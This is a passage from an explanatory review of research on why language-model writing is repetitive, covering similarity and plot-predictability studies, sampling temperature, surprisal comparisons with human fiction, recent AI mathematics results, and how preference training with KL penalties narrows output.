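| Love | 0.769 | 41% | 3.31 |
| Hope | 0.839 | 24% | 4.42 |
| Food | 0.741 | 24% | 4.33 |
| Nature | 0.789 | 23% | 4.90 |

The choice of measure matters. Metaphors about hope, for example, score almost as high for similarity as those about time, but they contain far more ideas. Part of the difference may arise because the similarity column compares metaphors from the same model, while the idea columns pool metaphors from all 15 models.

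### What counts as unusually alike

A similarity of 0.8 looks high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests partly because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

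They estimated this baseline from the original study's answers in two ways. In the first, Claude sorted answers to 15 requests by idea. In the second, a clustering program grouped answers to 50 requests by their embeddings. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 by the first method, with 20% of them above 0.8, and 0.72 by the second, with 32% above 0.8. Many pairs that pass the 0.8 threshold may therefore have little in common beyond the request.

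Jiang and colleagues found 61.2% of all pairs above 0.8, which is 3.1 times the first baseline and 1.9 times the second. Model answers to the same request are therefore more alike than different ideas on a shared topic would be, but the difference is much smaller than the original comparison implied.

The true excess could be larger. Schaeffer and colleagues measured their baseline only on model answers, so if models write about different ideas in the same tone, that similarity raises the baseline. Dividing ideas too finely would also raise it, because two versions of the river metaphor would then count as different ideas.

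The threshold is a crude test. When a random pair of answers that share an idea is compared with a random pair that do not, the first pair has the higher cosine similarity only about 73% of the time.

The comparison between models has a similar problem. The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, which seems high because the only reference point is a single model. If the answers showed no sign of which model wrote them, a random 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models were still fairly distinguishable on this measure.

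### The missing human comparison

Neither study shows whether people's answers would vary more. The river has been a common metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and a thousand people asked for a time metaphor might also choose it very often, in which case the models would be reproducing a human habit. If only 30% of people chose it, the models' answers would be much less varied than those of the writers they learned from.

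Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on three requests. They suspected that language models had written most of the crowdworkers' answers, so they did not use the results. Researchers who want a human baseline now have to verify that people wrote it.

Studies of other tasks do compare models with people. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a group of models, and found that the models' answers varied much less, even after adjusting for differences in how the two groups structured their responses. In a sample of 2,200 college admissions essays, a form closer to ordinary writing, Moon and colleagues found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay (*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, 2026). These findings make it likely that models' outputs vary less than people's on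 many open-ended tasks, but they don't measure the difference on the requests that Jiang and colleagues used.

### Plots that repeat

In longer writing, two texts can share events without sharing many words. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up!*, in which a man in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

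To measure such echoes, Xu and colleagues cut a story into short segments. They then had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the story, and GPT-4 checked which continuations contained a similar event. The score for a segment is

SG = Σⱼ λʲ (−ln pⱼ) / Σⱼ λʲ

where pⱼ is the share of continuations from point j that contain the event. They set λ to 0.9, which gives more weight to continuations from early in the story, since an event that a model produces from the first few lines is especially predictable. An event in half of the continuations contributes 0.69 and an event in one of the 20 contributes 3.0.

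An event that appears in none of them would have an infinite score, so the calculation needs a cap. In the paper's worked example, the highest score is 13.82, which corresponds to a probability of one in a million. Because scores jump from 3.0 to 13.82, a story's average depends heavily on how many of its events have no echo.

The researchers scored 50 stories from Reddit and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same premises. The human plots scored significantly higher. The models' plots also resembled each other. When GPT-4 wrote the alternative continuations for Llama's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, compared with a gap of more than 6 between Llama and the human writers.

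Four people also rated how surprising they found 159 segments of Llama's stories, and their average ratings correlated with the scores at 0.55. Paraphrasing human stories changed the scores by only 4% on average, so the score depends mostly on events rather than wording.

However, this comparison also lacks a human baseline. Models wrote all the alternative continuations, so a high score for a human story means that models rarely generate its events. Twenty people continuing the same opening might also repeat each other's plot events. The cross-model test still shows that GPT-4 and Llama share a set of plot events that human authors use less often, which is a weakness for anyone who wants an unexpected story.

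### Whether models are becoming more alike

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old models, so the problem could have faded since. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues, along with the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they compared answers from different companies' models using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

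On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the oldest group to below 0.40 in the newest. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random per company in each group, and the trend was always downward.

The direction of the trend is therefore fairly secure, but its meaning is less certain. Each model answered each request only once, so the data cannot show whether individual models have become more repetitive. For the Alternate Uses Task, the researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so newer models may be suggesting the same uses or may just be writing lists of similar length and format. Patel and colleagues leave tests of response length and structure to future work. The drop on ordinary requests is also small enough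 that users would probably not notice it.

Newer models do not seem to repeat themselves any less either. Across their 12 metaphor topics, Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. The original study found that this similarity typically exceeds 0.8, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and models.

### Asking for variety

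Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt would help, and wrote five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about [topic]." In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery who avoids clichés. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

All five prompts increased the average distance between answers. The poet prompt increased it most, from 0.34 to 0.44 across all models' answers. It also made answers about 26% shorter, so longer answers do not explain the gain.

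The effect on ideas was less clear. Claude labelled samples of the answers to the original prompt, the poet prompt and the prompt that said to avoid what other models would write. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under both new prompts. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers Claude could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may have been original metaphors that appeared only a few times, and others may have been too muddled to label. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

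The prompts also did little to separate the models from each other. Each model's answers spread out, but under the poet prompt the average directions of the different models' answers were no further apart than before. Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for design problems in *IDEAFix*. They tested five models with 25 prompts, many based on brainstorming and other creativity methods, and found that simple prompts could make individual ideas more original, but the models' ideas remained alike. A better prompt may therefore give a person a more interesting answer that is still similar to what other people get with the same prompt.

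More elaborate prompts can make AI-written long fiction more varied. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write opening chapters of literary novels. With a one-line prompt, the chapters had an average similarity of 0.682. Adding detailed instructions, a planning step and one of 233 invented author biographies, chosen at random for each chapter, lowered this to 0.580. A set of 258 prize-winning or shortlisted human novels scored 0.635, so on this measure the chapters from the elaborate prompts were more varied than the human novels.

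Much of that variety came from the biographies. Chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than under the one-line prompt. The experiment shows that a user can get varied chapters by supplying varied material. The comparison with human novels is uneven, because the novelists were not answering a common request and Wilkens represented each novel by an average over its full text, which probably smooths out some of the differences between books.

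Other attempts have had less success. Xu and colleagues tried 20 different instructions for writing stories and found little difference in how often the plots echoed. They also had GPT-4 write a story piece by piece, generating 100 candidates at each step and keeping the one with the fewest echoes. The result matched human scores when checked against 20 continuations, but fell well short when checked against 100. The search also took about 2,000 times as many model calls as writing the story in one pass, which is too many for everyday use. Changing the prompts and sampling settings for the admissions essays did not close the gap with human writers either.

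Even so, the prompting results weaken the argument that only changes to training can restore variety. Jiang and colleagues drew that conclusion from the failure of min-p sampling, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one method's failure is little evidence about other methods. They add that min-p's failure is unsurprising, because the human ratings collected by its inventors show no gain in diversity. Jiang and colleagues also did not test any change to training.

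When a prompt succeeds in getting less common ideas from a model, it shows that the model can produce more than its default answer, but it doesn't show where the sameness comes from either. A model might often use the river metaphor because it is common in human writing, or because post-training made a common answer even more likely. In both cases, an instruction to avoid clichés could push the model towards something else. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give the same request for metaphors to a model before and after post-training.

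## What next-word prediction and sampling do to originality

A language model trained to predict the next word learns how often each word occurs, but it doesn't have to choose the most common one every time. Next-word prediction is therefore not enough to explain why machine prose is formulaic, though it is the simplest explanation.

### Predicting well without being predictable

Suppose writers follow "time is a" with "river" 60% of the time and "thief" 40% of the time. Under the pretraining penalty of −ln p, a model that assigns those same probabilities has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that assigns 90% to "river" and 10% to "thief" has an average penalty of 0.98, because the 2.3 penalty for every "thief" outweighs the reduction in its penalty for "river".

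Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the variety in its training text. If the model matched it perfectly and a program sampled from its unaltered probabilities, "thief" would come up as often as it does in human writing. Rivers would still be a common choice, as they are for people, but the output would be no more predictable than the training text.

The argument applies to a program that always takes the most likely word, which would write "river" every time. Whether it applies to any other program depends on how the program samples and how closely the model's probabilities match human writing.

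### Why a higher temperature adds errors

If sampling can make prose predictable, raising the temperature looks like an easy cure. Suppose a model gives "river" 60%, "thief" 25% and "weaver" 14%, and divides the last 1% equally among 1,000 words that make no sense there. Rounded to the nearest per cent, the chances at different temperatures are:

| Temperature | "river" | "thief" | "weaver" | Any of the 1,000 misfits |
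|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 25% | 14% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 22% | 15% | 25% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 hardly helps the less common metaphors. "Weaver" gains about one percentage point and "thief" loses three. Nearly all of the probability that "river" loses goes to the misfits, because there are so many of them. If every word in a 20-word sentence carried the same risk, the chance of a sentence without a misfit would fall from 82% to 0.3%. The model also has to continue from whatever word the program picked, so one bad word can lead to others.

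Temperature acts only on probabilities, so it treats unusual words the same whether or not they fit. This is why the output of the small Llama model that Parupudi and colleagues tested became incoherent at a temperature of 1.5. Many programs reduce this problem with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely words, up to a combined probability of, say, 95%. In the example, that would remove all the misfits, but it would also remove any good word that the model had ranked among them.

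### How surprising models find human stories

If a model's probabilities matched human writing, it would assign human sentences about the same probability as its own. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested this on 28 open models. Sui gave each model a story up to a certain sentence and had it write the next one at temperature 1, in the same number of tokens as the human sentence. The model then scored both sentences. Sui repeated this throughout each story.

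The stories came from The New Yorker, which published them between 2010 and 2019, and from Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. Sui left out stories longer than 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The main score was average surprisal,

−(1/n) Σ ln P(tᵢ | all earlier text)

where tᵢ is the i-th of the sentence's n tokens. The typical human sentence scored between 2.03 and 3.90 times as high as the model's own, depending on the model and the collection. These are some of the ratios for The New Yorker:

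| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

Post-training teaches instruction-tuned models to follow requests, and reasoning models also learn to work through a problem before answering. Both usually had wider gaps than their base models, although Llama and Mistral hardly changed. The gap widened less in larger models. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction tuning raised the ratio by 38% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 8% in the 32-billion-parameter one. The models received only the raw story, with no instruction or chat format, so the test doesn't show how an assistant writes when asked for a story.

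A more serious problem is that each model scored its own writing. In the notation of information theory, the average surprisal of human text under a model is

H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where p stands for the true probabilities of human writing and q for the model's. H(p) measures how unpredictable human writing really is, and KL(p‖q) is the extra surprise caused by the model's mistakes about it. The model's own text scores only H(q), with no such extra term. A model that misjudges human writing would therefore find it more surprising than its own even if the two were equally varied.

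Sui checked for this by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct score the human sentences and sentences from four other instruction-tuned models. The ratio shrank to between 1.02 and 1.16, so most of the original gap came from each model scoring its own writing.

Sui also measured how much the earlier part of a story helps to predict the next sentence, by scoring each sentence with and without it. For The New Yorker, the earlier part made each token of a human sentence about 3.7 times as probable, compared with 5.6 to 6.9 times for the models' sentences. This difference held when the scorer changed. The models seem to stay closer to what the story has already set up. In a separate collection, the difference was about 25% larger for fiction than for essays or news, while the surprisal ratios were similar for all three.

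The independent check did not include any base models, so the base models' ratios of just over 2 may also be mostly an effect of self-scoring. The study is therefore weak evidence that next-word prediction by itself makes prose predictable. It is better evidence about post-training, because a model's surprisal at its own text doesn't involve human writing. Surprisal was lower in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version in nine of the 11 families that had both. In Gemma-3-4B, it fell from the equivalent of choosing among 3.1 equally likely tokens to 2.1. It rose slightly in Llama and Mistral, so post-training doesn't always narrow a model's choices. Sui suspects that preference rewards are partly responsible where it does.

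Less predictable writing is not necessarily better. Sui compared surprisal with quality scores from a model that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on experts' preferences. The average correlation was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for model-written sentences. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, although the paper's conclusion describes the relationship as strong. The human raters in the automatic evaluation study slightly preferred more predictable stories.

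### Planning the punchline first

Surprisal measures a text one token at a time, but some creative work depends on a choice the writer makes before the first word. For example, the writer of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" needs the punchline before writing the question, to find two ideas that it connects.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token training is bad at teaching this kind of planning. They built four artificial tasks whose answers a computer can check. In the one closest to the joke, each "parent" in a hidden network has several "children". The model sees examples that list two children and then their parent, and must produce new examples. In another, it must find three points in a network that are all linked to each other. In the last two, it must produce a scrambled list of links that can be rearranged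 into a circle or a line, loosely like a plot whose pieces must fit together by the end.

The score is the fraction of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data, and not repeats of earlier outputs.

The natural way to solve the first task is to pick a parent and then two of its children. But when the model learns to predict the parent, it has already seen both children, so it can just look up which parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" cheat, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, training no longer teaches it to choose the parent in advance, so it has to learn which children can follow which other children instead. With 100 parents and 50 children each, the natural method requires learning about 5,000 facts, while the alternative requires about 250,000.

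One study compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that don't reveal the earlier part of the answer. In teacherless training, the model predicts all of an answer's tokens at once. Diffusion models start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several steps. Adding teacherless training raised the score of Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, nearly fivefold on two network tasks. A small diffusion model also scored up to five times as high as a GPT-2 model of similar size, although teacherless training did little for GPT-2. In most cases, the models trained only on next tokens scored badly because they copied their training examples.

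Nagarajan and colleagues also tried to get variety without raising the temperature. They put a random string of characters, called a seed, in front of each training example, then gave the model new seeds in testing. The model produced varied, valid answers even when it always output the most likely token. Without a seed, Gemma scored almost zero, even with temperature sampling. One possible reason is that a seed fixes one idea at the start, whereas temperature sampling makes a new random choice at every token. The researchers say they don't fully understand why seeds work.

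It is unclear how much of this applies to fiction. In a test on news summaries, the larger models trained to predict several tokens at once wrote only slightly more varied summaries than next-token models did at the same quality. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data, and commercial models are trained on a great deal. They describe next-token training as inefficient for such tasks rather than incapable of them. A model can also decide the punchline in an outline before it writes the story, which would remove much of the difficulty. The experiments did not cover this kind of reasoning or reinforcement learning, but the researchers doubt that writing out ideas one by one is an efficient way to search a large space.

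### Can a model leave its training data behind?

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on token order. His *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes three ways of going beyond known examples. Suppose we know the values at only two points on a flat map, (0, 0) and (2, 0). Estimating the value at (1, 0), between them, is interpolation. Estimating the value at (5, 0), further along the same line, is extrapolation. Ord calls estimating the value at (1, 3), which is off the line, hyperpolation.

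Interpolation covers every weighted average of the known points, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Extrapolation also allows weights that are negative or greater than 1, as long as the total is still 1. For example, −1.5 × (0, 0) + 2.5 × (2, 0) gives (5, 0). No such weights give (1, 3).

Hyperpolation can sometimes be more than guesswork. A lamp near a wall can cast a patch of light whose edge follows the curve √(x² + 1). Replacing the 1 with y² gives √(x² + y²), which describes a cone. The cone is simpler than the curve and explains it, so someone who has seen only the patch on the wall can work out where the light falls in the rest of the room.

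Ord suggests that generative models can blend what they have seen, or extrapolate from it by exaggerating, but have trouble going in new directions. On this view, a good parody of Oscar Wilde is extrapolation, while Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* and Allen Ginsberg's *Howl* went in new directions. He acknowledged that this is hard to measure, but pointed to the apparent lack of any new results in mathematics or science from large general-purpose models as suggestive evidence. A popular blog post based on his paper, *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*, put the number of wholly AI-driven scientific discoveries at "precisely zero".

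### New mathematics by AI

That evidence is out of date. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

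On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ, where the arithmetic wraps around at some number p, as hours do on a clock. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

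Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, includes messages with her first reactions. In them, she wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing out a proposed solution so that a few random checks can show whether it is sound. Earlier attempts used two known codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck.

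Moshkovitz then studied the proof for several weeks with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. She still considered the new code the main innovation, according to the announcement of her lecture in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). By then she was calling the code "Hadamard with a noise test".

AI has also proved things that many experts thought were false, which a model that could only repeat the prevailing opinion would not have done. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers had been trying to find ω since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues being extremely confident that ω was 2, but in November OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

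These results refute the claim that language models can't produce new ideas of value. They don't settle whether the models hyperpolate, because Ord's definition requires a space with known dimensions, and nobody has agreed on the dimensions of the space of mathematical ideas. Moshkovitz's first description makes the new code sound like a departure from all earlier codes, while her later name for it suggests a known code with something added. The Erdős result combined existing ideas from separate fields, which Boden would call combinational creativity. Many admired human inventions can also be described either as departures from earlier work or as additions to it.

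The proofs show that a system built on a language model can be highly original in at least one field. They don't show that next-word prediction alone is enough, because developers also train models for mathematics with reinforcement learning, which Nagarajan and colleagues left out of their argument.

### A proof can be checked

Mathematics has an advantage over fiction because a computer can check proofs. Ord asks how evolution, which has no imagination, produced eyes and wings. He answers that random mutation can specify organisms unlike any that came before, and the environment tests which of them work. In mathematics, Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer do the testing by verifying every step, however strange the idea behind it. An AI system can therefore try many unlikely approaches and keep the one that passes. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved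 the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean proof of the hypothesis, which a researcher produced with Anthropic's models in November, is 17.4 million lines long.

The checker tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether it is well written. A model can evidently invent a new mathematical object and still explain it badly. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and complained that it included irrelevant citations and used earlier results without explanation.

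Stories and jokes have no such checker. A writer can generate a thousand unusual openings at a high temperature, but someone still has to find the good ones. The Llama judge couldn't help with this, because it gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Developers training a model to write better fiction usually have to rely on raters' preferences.

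## How training on human preferences narrows and flattens output

Training a model on raters' preferences can make its output repetitive even when the training works as intended, and a short formula shows how. It is harder to explain why the prose also turns out bland or showy, and most writing on that question is informed opinion.

### What preference training aims for

In RLHF, the model earns a reward for each answer and pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty helps to keep the text coherent. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

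Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward and π₀ holds the starting model's probabilities. KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) measures how far the model has drifted, and β sets how much the drift costs.

Putting both terms under one logarithm turns the objective into a constant minus β KL(π‖π\*), where

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so π\* is the best possible result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. The inventors of DPO derived their method from the same formula, so in theory it has the same target.

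Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%. Raters like all three but score the river 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the river's share by e², or about 7.4. After rescaling, the river has 88%, the thief 7% and the weaver 5%, and the effective number of metaphors falls from 2.8 to 1.6. A model that always chose the river would get a higher reward but also a larger penalty. Its reward minus penalty would be 0.131, compared with 0.143 for the 88% mixture.

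If raters scored the three metaphors equally, the shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily reduce variety, but it does when the reward favours an answer that was already common. A weaker penalty magnifies the effect, and halving β to 0.05 would raise the river metaphor's share to 98%.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters might favour the river simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to trust text that is easy to process. They use the starting model's own probabilities as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

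r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, only the power γ changes their relative shares. If α equals β, γ is 2, and squaring the shares in the example gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect if it acted on whole answers instead of tokens.

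Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated assistants' answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer's predicted chance of being rated the more helpful of the pair rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the probability gap went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

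This is good evidence that ratings and familiarity are correlated, but the cause may not be bias. A clear, well-organised answer can be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one, and raters would be right to prefer it. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. Those comparisons did not control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 supplied the preferences. The datasets contain general assistant answers and summaries, so they provide little direct evidence about how people rate fiction.

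The size of the effect is also uncertain, and could be trivial or severe depending on the penalty, β. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two 100-token answers, the estimate of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 when converted to the formula's scale. With β at 0.1, the power would then be only 1.06, and the river's share would barely change. With β at 0.001, the power would be 6.7, and the river's share would rise from 50% to 97%.

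If raters do have this bias, collecting more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would preserve it. The same paper found no built-in tendency towards collapse in supervised fine-tuning, which could raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the target data.

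### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, called verbalized sampling, that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, and the most typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a range of jokes.

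In one test, researchers asked a model to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye,". With the ordinary prompt, all three example stories began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one was about a childhood friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapsed at his turntables.

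Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased diversity, measured by average cosine distance, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
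| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, the plain list made almost no difference, so the probabilities seem to have helped.

An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) was less favourable to verbalized sampling, which performed about the same as asking for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse. On a set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the target with the list prompt and 87% when the researchers also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92% to 94%. Naming many valid answers is a different task from writing stories, so these results don't contradict the human ratings, but they make the benefit of asking for probabilities less certain.

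The evidence on quality is weaker because another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the scoring. Its quality scores for poems were similar overall, although the basic version of the method lowered the quality of smaller models' writing. Generating five candidates also takes more time and computation than generating one.

In one model family, verbalized sampling preserved about two-thirds of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with less than a quarter for ordinary prompting. Much of the variety was therefore still available. This doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the collapse, because verbalized sampling might work whatever the cause. For example, a model writing a list can see its earlier entries and avoid repeating them.

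### How small differences in reward become large ones

Typicality bias is a fault in the ratings. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective can cause collapse even with good data and perfect optimisation. For any two answers, the optimum gives

ln(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

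They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely, the one with a reward 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and two good metaphors will rarely score exactly the same. With a penalty this weak, an error in the reward model could decide which metaphor the trained model writes.

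Exact ties are common in mathematics, where every correct answer may receive a reward of 1. The formula then preserves the starting ratio, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. Preference training can make an unusual answer more likely relative to a common one only if the unusual answer gets a higher reward. In the metaphor example, the weaver starts at 20% and the river at 50%, so with β at 0.1 the weaver would need an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 2.5, or about 0.09, to become as likely as the river.

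*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to prove that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the two papers define collapse differently. The exponential in that optimum is never zero, so every answer that had some probability at the start keeps some. But an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice, so the proof doesn't ensure that a writer who wants a second idea will get one.

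GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. With the standard method, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum cannot fully explain this result, because equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, and nothing in the formula would lead a run to settle on 2.

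The researchers then changed the reward by giving each good answer y a bonus of β ln(π₀(z)/π₀(y)), where z is the most common good answer. In the metaphor example, the thief would get a bonus of about 0.05 and the weaver about 0.09, and all three metaphors would end up with equal shares. In the number task, many runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

The change had less effect on creative requests. Standard training had left the average number of distinct kinds of answer almost the same, at 3.9 or 4.0 compared with 4.0 in the untrained model, so there was little lost variety to restore on that measure. The better of two versions of the change raised the average to 4.6, but its embedding diversity was no better than with standard training.

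### Common answers get more practice

The unexplained runs in the number task may be a result of how models learn. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising expected return, meaning the average reward over the model's own attempts. A model attempts its common answers more often, so those answers have more influence on its training. In an idealised case, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

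d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

Suppose a model writes a river metaphor 40% of the time, a weaver metaphor 20% of the time and something unusable the other 40%. Both metaphors get a reward of 1 and the unusable text gets 0. The two metaphors have the same advantage, but the river is twice as common, so it gains faster. If training follows this equation until only 1% of the output is unusable, the river metaphor makes up about 88% of the output and the weaver metaphor about 11%. Their ratio has grown from 2:1 to 8:1, although raters never preferred one to the other. The KL-penalised optimum would have kept it at 2:1.

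Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable and stating that their equation holds regardless of any KL penalty, because their proof leaves the penalty out. With a penalty, the objective has a single optimum, and training for long enough under ideal conditions would return to it. In practice, developers often use a weak penalty and stop training early, so the advantage of common answers could dominate. That would fit the number task, where a run that happened to produce a few more 2s early on might have ended up producing only 2s.

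Their remedy is to divide each reward by the answer's share of the current batch. If six of eight attempts use the river and two use the weaver, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each river answer and 4 for each weaver answer. They tested this on a small Gemma model with puzzles that have several valid solutions. The share of solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% when inferring causes and from 32% to 90% when reconstructing three-dimensional shapes.

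They did not test the method on prose, where it would be harder to apply. Two causal diagrams are either the same or different, but two stories are almost never identical, so a developer would first have to decide when two stories express the same idea. A large bonus for rarity would also magnify the error whenever a reward model gave nonsense a high score.

### How the three explanations differ

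All three explanations describe how even careful training can make the starting model's most likely outputs more likely still. They differ on what would happen if raters did not prefer familiar text. On the typicality account, the model would keep its original spread among equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues would expect this only if the rewards were almost exactly tied or the penalty was strong. Sinha and colleagues would expect the spread to narrow anyway. Developers could test these predictions by training the same model on story ratings adjusted to remove any link with familiarity, then repeating the training with different penalties.

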